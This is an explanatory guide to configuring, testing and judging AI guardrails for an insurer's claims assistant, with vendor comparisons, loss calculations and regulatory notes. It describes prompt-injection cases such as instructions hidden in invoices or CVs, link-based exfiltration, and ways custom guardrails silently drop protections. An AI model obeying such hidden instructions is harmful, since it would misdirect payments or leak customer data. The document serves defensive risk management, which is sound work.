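If a large insurer has several teams building assistants, a floor, meaning a minimum strictness for guardrail settings, can stop one of them from choosing very weak settings. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a floor prevents developers from creating or updating a template that is less strict than the minimum. At project level, it can also screen traffic to Google's Gemini models and tool servers. For Gemini, the customer chooses whether to block violations or only record them.

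However, a setting lower in the organisation overrides a conflicting one above it. Each project can inherit the floor, replace it with a custom one or disable it. Suppose the insurer's head office requires every template to flag possible prompt attacks at any level of confidence. The claims project could set a custom floor that lets templates flag only high-confidence attacks, and its developers could then create a template that head office meant to forbid. Managing floors requires a particular permission, which head office should give to very few people.

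A new floor also doesn't correct existing templates. Google reports templates that don't meet the floor as high-severity findings, but only to Security Command Center Premium or Enterprise customers. Since 21 October 2026, customers have been able to use organisation policies to require certain filters in all new or updated templates, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. These policies are separate from floors, so they may still apply in a project that has disabled its floor, but the insurer should test this.

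Microsoft's equivalent lets administrators set minimum controls for models across a subscription or a smaller group of resources. A policy can report violations or, where Microsoft supports it, prevent new ones, but existing violations remain until someone fixes them (Microsoft). Administrators can also make exceptions, which Microsoft suggests for test environments and for older deployments that can't meet new requirements, though some of those older deployments may need the protection most.

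If an agent in Foundry has its own guardrail, that guardrail fully replaces the model's, so a minimum set for models doesn't protect the agent. Microsoft's newer compliance dashboard also covers agents, so the insurer should look up both the claims assistant and its model there.

AWS's gateway combines rules more safely. It blocks an action if any active policy forbids it, so adding another prohibition can't weaken the existing ones.

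### A custom guardrail that protects less than the default

Suppose the claims assistant inherits Microsoft's default guardrail from its model. In its first month, the guardrail blocks several accident reports and the message "ignore my previous message, I attached the wrong invoice". A developer then creates a guardrail for the assistant, sets the violence filter to High, deletes the check for direct prompt attacks and adds the document check for tool responses.

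| Check | Inherited default | Assistant's own guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | Blocks medium and high severity | Blocks only high severity |
| Hate, sexual content and self-harm | Blocks medium and high severity | Unchanged |
| Direct prompt attacks | On | Off |
| Hidden instructions in tool responses | Off | On |

The model's guardrail no longer runs underneath, although the developer might reasonably assume it does. Direct attacks typed into the chat therefore now get through. Microsoft's restriction on turning off content filters doesn't cover the check for direct prompt attacks.

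The new guardrail protects better against tampered invoices that arrive through a tool. A test using only the messages that had caused complaints would also show an improvement, since those messages would all get through. The developer would discover the lost protection only by rerunning the full set of attacks. It would have been safer to keep all the default checks, add the document check and change one filter at a time.

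### Vendor updates and new models

A guardrail's behaviour can change while its settings stay the same. In March 2026, Google Cloud updated its prompt-attack detection to reduce false alarms and missed attacks. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists another version on 12 November, with higher recall for hidden instructions and tool calls. These updates probably help most customers, but a threshold that suited the old detector may not suit the new one.

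Some vendors let customers control when they upgrade. Google has a setting for the filter version, and AWS's tiers serve a similar purpose. AWS accepts untested thresholds as a reason to stay on the Classic tier when checking replies against source documents. Lakera lists retrained detectors in numbered software releases, so customers who run the software themselves can presumably decide when to upgrade.

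Other customers have had trouble finding out whether anything changed. In *Updates to content filtering*, a Microsoft customer described a problem that began in July 2025 but was gone when they retried the same prompt, model and settings. The customer couldn't find a record of any changes and feared that another "stealth" update would bring the problem back.

In early 2026, jaehyung1.lee, at LG Electronics, made a similar complaint that the filter's behaviour had changed in production. Microsoft's summary of the case described sensitive prompts passing a filter with a high threshold, and Microsoft resolved it by recommending different settings. The customer may have had the wrong settings all along, and such a configuration mistake is hard to tell from a vendor's update.

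The insurer can make this easier by sending the same 200 or so labelled prompts to the guardrail every night. If the results change when nobody at the insurer has touched the settings, the vendor has probably changed the guardrail. Saving the raw scores gives earlier warning, because scores can move before any verdict changes. If the guardrail uses a language model as a judge, some variation from night to night is normal.

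Changing the assistant's own model can also affect filtering. *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades*, a forum post from November 2025, reports that the content filter rejected prompts that had worked before a move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. One possible cause is that Microsoft assigns its default guardrail to new deployments, so custom settings don't carry over unless someone reassigns them.

### New traffic, exceptions and alert fatigue

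Microsoft points out that live traffic always differs from the test set and that the documents an assistant retrieves change over time. The insurer's own decisions have larger effects. If it starts selling policies in Poland or connects a repair firm's booking system, the guardrail may have to check text that nobody has tested it on.

Exceptions tend to accumulate, because staff add one after each complaint and have little reason to remove any. In September 2026, Google Cloud made them easier to add with a preview feature that uses lists of words, phrases and text patterns to reduce false alarms. An insurer that added two exceptions a week would have more than 100 after a year, and its staff might no longer remember why they added many of them.

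Each exception should have an owner, a written reason, an expiry date and a test attack that the guardrail must still catch. The number of exceptions matters less than how much text they exempt. A single exception covering every document from a repair firm could be more dangerous than 50 that each cover one phrase.

Reviewers are likely to develop alert fatigue, although this is an inference and not a documented guardrail failure. At the 0.9% precision calculated earlier, they would see more than 100 false alarms for each attack and might start approving everything out of habit. The insurer can measure this by adding harmless copies of known attacks to the queue. If reviewers approve 3 out of 20, they are missing about 15% of the attacks they review. Sending reviewers only the flagged payments would shorten the queue, while someone checks the other alarms for trends.

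Automated monitoring can help, but its samples may be unrepresentative. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) describes a preview feature that evaluates the most informative live interactions. This is good for finding failures but not for estimating how common they are, so the insurer should also keep reviewing a small random sample. Another preview feature scores harmful behaviour and wrongful refusals separately.

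### Owners and retests

The table suggests owners for a company with no security specialists.

| Task | Owner | Figures to watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central minimums | Head of IT | Agents without a guardrail; projects that override the floor |
| Nightly test and technical faults | Development team | Changed verdicts; failed checks; delay |
| Reviewing flagged claims | Claims team leader | Share of claims stopped; precision; planted attacks missed |
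| Exceptions | Manager responsible for the assistant | Share of text exempted; exceptions past their expiry date |
| Written rules | Claims manager who knows the rule | Errors on the rule's test cases |

Someone must also be responsible for the technical account behind a guardrail. If a Databricks customer creates its own judging endpoint, the endpoint runs with its owner's permissions. If the owner loses access to the underlying model, the check fails and an enforcing guardrail blocks every request. The insurer should therefore assign ownership of the endpoint to an account that will still exist after any one employee leaves.

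Retests should follow changes, with a regular test in case nobody notices one:

| Change | What to retest |
| --- | --- |
| New detector version, or a shift in the nightly results | The full labelled test |
| New model behind the assistant | Whether the guardrail fires, then the full test |
| New tool | Its ordinary output, attacks hidden in its results, and whole claims that use it |
| New language or group of users | Harmless requests and attacks typical of that group |
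| New threshold, exception or written rule | The cases that prompted the change, then every attack |
| No change for three months | The full test with recent traffic and newly written attacks |

If a retest fails, the insurer should return to the last settings that passed, and to the previous detector version if the vendor still offers it. AWS also lets customers move an active policy back to log-only mode, which stops false blocks within seconds but also removes the policy's protection. A person should therefore approve the affected payments until developers fix the problem.

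## Deciding whether the guardrail is adequate

A guardrail is adequate for a deployment if the harm still expected with it in place is within a limit that a named person accepts. That harm depends on what the system can access and do, so the same product with the same settings can be adequate for one assistant but not for another. A guardrail can pass every retest and still be inadequate, because the tests measure how often it misses an attack, not how much harm a miss can do.

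The insurer should set the limit before it looks at any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever loss remains. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in August 2026. It tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

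A useful limit covers both the expected annual loss and the largest single loss. The head of claims might accept losses of €20,000 a year and €5,000 in any one incident, but no leak affecting more than one customer. DIGIT reports that the NCSC's guidance from May makes a person accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access it gets, the safeguards and the consequences. That person should be someone who would have to explain a loss, so the head of claims is a better choice than the developer who set up the guardrail.

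Six questions lead to a verdict:

| Question | Where to find the answer | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a check run on everything the system reads and does? | The audit of settings, confirmed with test attacks | Nothing inspects scanned invoices |
| How often does the guardrail miss attacks and stop honest requests? | The held-out test | The only figures come from the vendor |
| What is the worst that one missed attack could do? | A list of every record and tool the system can reach | Nobody knows the largest payment it could make |
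| What would stop the attack after a miss? | Permissions, limits and approvals, each tested | The only answer is that the model would probably refuse |
| Can someone change the settings quickly? | The date of the last change, and who made it | Every change needs a consultant |
| How good is the evidence for these answers? | Sample sizes and dates | The tests are older than the current model or tools |

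A good answer to one question can sometimes make up for a poor answer to another. If other controls limit the loss from any missed attack to €50, a guardrail that catches only a third of attacks may be adequate. But a guardrail that catches 99% is inadequate if a single miss could cost more than the head of claims will accept.

The insurer can also trust some answers more than others. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the NCSC. The guidance warns that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. That may be too pessimistic for a narrow system like the claims assistant. Still, no test of a classifier is as conclusive as checking a €500 payment limit by trying to pay €501.

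### Why a filter can't be the only barrier

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains why prompt attacks are so hard to eliminate. It compares them with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part of a request is data, so the database never runs that part as a command.

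A language model has no equivalent boundary, because it predicts the next token from all the text it receives, whether from the developer or from an invoice. Training and special markers make a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but they don't rule it out. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that no product can remove the remaining risk. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, likewise said in 2025 that it was unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists.

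Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a guardrail that is itself a language model has the same weakness. This applies less to a classifier that only returns a score, because an attack can lower the score but can't make the classifier draft a payment.

Attackers can also try again. If a guardrail catches 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who sees which ones fail can improve the next one. The NCSC's advice to log failed tool calls helps here because a run of failures may be an attacker practising.

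Permissions and payment limits have faults too. Developers misconfigure them, and according to Turner, the NCSC has warned that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in technical controls. But once a developer has fixed a faulty payment limit, an attacker can't get around it by rewording an invoice.

### What still protects the insurer after a miss

David C suggests assuming that an attacker who gets through can do anything the model's tools allow. Under that assumption, letting the claims assistant read a repair firm's invoice amounts to giving the firm a login to the claims system. If the insurer would never do that, it needs something besides the guardrail between the invoice and the tools.

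David C also cites a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the invoice, the claims assistant could then only state an amount and ask for payment, as the repair firm can. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from doing its job, which requires it to both read invoices and draft payments.

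**Data separation** offers a way round this. One component, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount, the date and the firm's registration number. Ordinary code then checks that each has the right format. A second component drafts the payment from those three fields and never sees the invoice. A hidden instruction wouldn't fit into a date, but it could still make the first component report €4,800 instead of €480, so separation limits the attack but doesn't prevent it. The joint guidance similarly recommends separate roles for reading and acting.

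**Permissions** work only if the model can't override them. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to have the systems that the assistant calls enforce permissions on every request, rather than let a language model decide whether an action is allowed. In an invented example from the joint guidance, an organisation reviews a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent's own account made the changes.

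Permissions do little to prevent misuse of access that the assistant needs. An assistant allowed to draft a payment on a given claim could still draft the wrong payment.

Payment limits restrict the damage in that case. The payment system should enforce them, because the model might not follow a limit that is only written in its instructions. The insurer also needs a limit on the daily total. With only a limit of €500 per payment, an attacker could attempt 40 payments of €500. Taking bank details from a list of accounts that staff have verified, instead of from the invoice, would prevent an attacker from using an invoice to redirect a payment to their own account.

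Human approval can catch a payment that satisfies every rule but makes no sense. The joint guidance says that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The reviewer should see the original invoice and the payee's account, since a misled assistant would probably also write a misleading summary.

A rough calculation shows how much a second barrier can add. Suppose the assistant faces 100 attacks a year and the guardrail catches 84.3% of them, the best recall in ML6's Dutch test. Suppose also that the assistant acts on 14 in every 123 attacks that reach it, as the model in Unit 42's test did. Each successful attack leads to a false payment of €5,000 unless a reviewer stops it, and reviewers miss 15% of these payments.

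| Protection | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- |
| Neither guardrail nor approval | €56,900 |
| Guardrail only | €8,900 |
| Approval only | €8,500 |
| Both | €1,300 |

In this example, approval alone protects the insurer about as well as the guardrail alone. The last figure is probably too low, because it is correct only if the guardrail, the model and the reviewer fail independently. A tampered invoice that looks ordinary could get past all three.

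### What OWASP, the NCSC and NIST advise

Official advice has moved towards limiting what an agent can do. OWASP's (2026) new list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models is the first edition to compare the experts' ranking with records of thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection is still first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that the records contain few prompt injection incidents. Some successful injections may be recorded only as data leaks or fraud, but the gap between the ranking and the records is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of how common prompt injection is.

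Excessive agency, giving a system more access or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth to third on the list. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says security must be designed on the assumption that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", with enforceable controls on what it can access and do. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says this is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident records agree most clearly. Several of the project's sponsors sell agent security and so gain from this emphasis, but the main recommendation, to give agents less access, requires no purchase.

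OWASP's separate list for agents has a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, also points deployers to established controls such as least privilege, isolated environments and audit logs.

In their joint guidance, the NCSC and its partners recommend guardrails such as prompt-injection filters, but say that input controls only "partially mitigate" many common risks. They advise organisations not to rely on a single security mechanism and not to let agents take high-impact actions without prior human approval. Turner reports that in its August advice, the NCSC accepts the guardrails built into AI services as a baseline but asks for more where a failure would exceed the organisation's risk tolerance.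 The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance.

The joint guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the claims assistant, because claims contain medical and bank details. But the same document gives detailed advice on approving high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. An insurer that does so should record why, and which controls it relies on.

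In its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to determine and document their own risk tolerance, decide whether a deployment should go ahead, and record the risks that remain. A guardrail's test results can inform the decision to deploy, but NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk.

### Evidence to request from a vendor

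The insurer should put its requests in writing before a trial, while the vendor still wants the sale.

| Request | Useful answer | Weak answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test data | Who wrote the prompts, how many there were, and whether the detector trained on similar ones | "Industry-standard benchmarks" |
| Settings | The product version and thresholds, and whether a new customer gets the same ones | Results from the strictest setting, with no false positive rate |
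| False positive rate | Measured on ordinary business messages, with the number of messages | A single accuracy or F1 score |
| Results by language | Recall and false positives in Dutch, on a stated number of prompts | A list of supported languages |
| Known limits | What happens to long documents, scans and encoded text | "None" |
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of new detector versions, with time to test them | A blog post after the update |
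| Independent testing | Written permission to attack the product in a trial account | A demonstration by the vendor |

David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors that understand how their product reduces the risk. Asking about known limits is a good way to tell these vendors apart. A vendor that discloses that its filter can't read scanned invoices has given the insurer information it can act on, and has probably tested scans.

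Vendors may have good reasons to refuse some requests, so a refusal doesn't show that the product performs badly. Publishing the test prompts would help attackers find wordings that get through and let competitors train on the prompts. A small vendor may never have measured its product's recall in Dutch.

A vendor's refusal to share results still leaves the insurer without evidence. If the insurer can fill the gap with its own tests, as it can for results in Dutch, it loses some time. Refusing to give a false positive rate is harder to excuse, since the number alone is of little use to an attacker. Refusing permission to test is the most serious, because then neither the vendor nor the insurer supplies any evidence, and the insurer should decide as if the guardrail caught nothing. If the deployment would still be within the limit, the insurer can use the product as an extra precaution.

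An insurer in the EU may be able to insist on contractual rights of access, inspection and audit. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, requires these rights in contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions. Whether a guardrail supports such a function depends on how much the insurer relies on the assistant.

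### What law and standards ask of the insurer

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. For insurance, its high-risk list covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health policies. Claims for burst pipes aren't on the list, so the claims assistant is probably not high-risk. That could change if the insurer used it to help price health insurance.

A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using one to price life or health insurance, an insurer must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the insurer should check the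 current consolidated text to see when they apply.

Some duties apply more widely. Under the Act as adopted, companies have had to take steps since February 2025 to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, though the Commission proposed relaxing this too. From August 2026, an AI system's provider must ensure that people who deal directly with the system can tell that it is AI. An insurer that builds an assistant and runs it under its own name is likely to count as the provider.

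ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to assess and treat risks, consider the effects on people, manage its suppliers and audit itself. An outside body can certify that it meets these requirements. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not how accurate its products are, so a vendor's certificate is no evidence that its guardrail catches attacks. The certificate also doesn't extend to the vendor's customers.

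Buying a guardrail therefore satisfies none of these requirements by itself, though it can help with several. Its logs can form part of the records, its test results can support a risk assessment, and human overseers can review the payments it flags. The insurer still has to appoint the overseers, tell policyholders that they are talking to an AI system and decide what risk to accept.

### An internal summariser: default settings may be enough

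Suppose the insurer gives its staff an assistant that summarises documents they already have permission to read. Only the employee who asked sees the summary. The assistant has no tools and no access to other files, so a missed attack could produce a misleading or offensive summary but couldn't make the assistant pay anyone or look anything up. The default settings may well be adequate, and a short test with ordinary claims documents would show whether the violence filter blocks too many of them.

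Even a system without tools can do damage if people act on what it writes. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model that scores it to approve the application. A builder could hide similar text in a damage report. Whether the guardrail is adequate therefore depends on staff reading the original document before they make an important decision. The software should also not automatically load images or links from a summary, because an attacker could use a web address to send confidential text out of the company.

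The defaults would stop being adequate if staff began to approve claims from summaries alone, or if a developer added web search, email or a shared archive. After any of these changes, an attack that the guardrail missed could do more harm, even though the guardrail and its test results would be the same.

### The claims assistant: tailoring is necessary

The default settings are inadequate for the claims assistant. The audit found that they can miss instructions hidden in uploaded files and don't cover the payment draft. The insurer needs to add the document and tool checks, test them on Dutch messages and scanned pages, and write a rule about other people's claims.

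The assistant could be adequate with those changes if it can open only the logged-in policyholder's file and a person approves every payment. In the earlier calculation, the guardrail and approval together bring the expected loss to about €1,300 a year, well under the example limit of €20,000. The €5,000 limit for a single incident needs a cap in the payment system, because an average doesn't show how large a single payment could be. The calculation also leaves out leaks, which the insurer has to judge separately, mainly by checking that the assistant can't open a second customer's file.

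The head of claims should withdraw approval if reviewers start missing many more planted attacks, if the guardrail no longer catches tampered invoices when retested, or if someone gives the assistant more access. The guardrail would need less tailoring if the insurer removed the record lookup and the payment tool, leaving an assistant that only explains how to make a claim. That may be the better choice for a company that has nobody to maintain the settings.

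### An agent that pays claims: no guardrail setting is enough alone

If the insurer lets the agent send payments without approval, the guardrail is the last check that can stop payment of a tampered invoice. No threshold makes it adequate for that role, because a stricter setting reduces misses but not the largest possible loss, and a patient attacker can keep trying. This arrangement would also go against the joint guidance, at least for payments large enough to count as high-impact.

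The insurer could make such an agent adequate by limiting what it can pay. For example, the payment system might allow automatic payments of up to €200 to accounts that staff have already verified, up to a total of €5,000 a day, and send everything else to a person. If an attack succeeded on the Friday of a long weekend and nobody noticed for four days, the insurer could lose at most €20,000 in payments. The head of claims can compare that figure with the limit per incident without knowing the guardrail's recall. It exceeds the example limit of €5,000, so the insurer would have to lower the daily total to €1,250 or have someone check payments every day.

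Staff also need a way to stop the agent immediately. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that this may take more than ending the AI process, and recommends being able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model. The insurer should also be able to freeze payments the agent has already queued.

EU data protection law also restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing to pay for a ruined kitchen could have such an effect, so if the agent would refuse a claim, it should instead pass it to a person with the authority to approve it.

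This verdict would change if there were proof that the payment system enforces its limits, or if payments were delayed long enough for staff to cancel a suspicious one. A better guardrail would not change it, even one with a recall of 99.9%. The insurer should go back to requiring approval for every payment if it discovers that the payment limits can be bypassed, or if it can no longer tell which payments the agent made.
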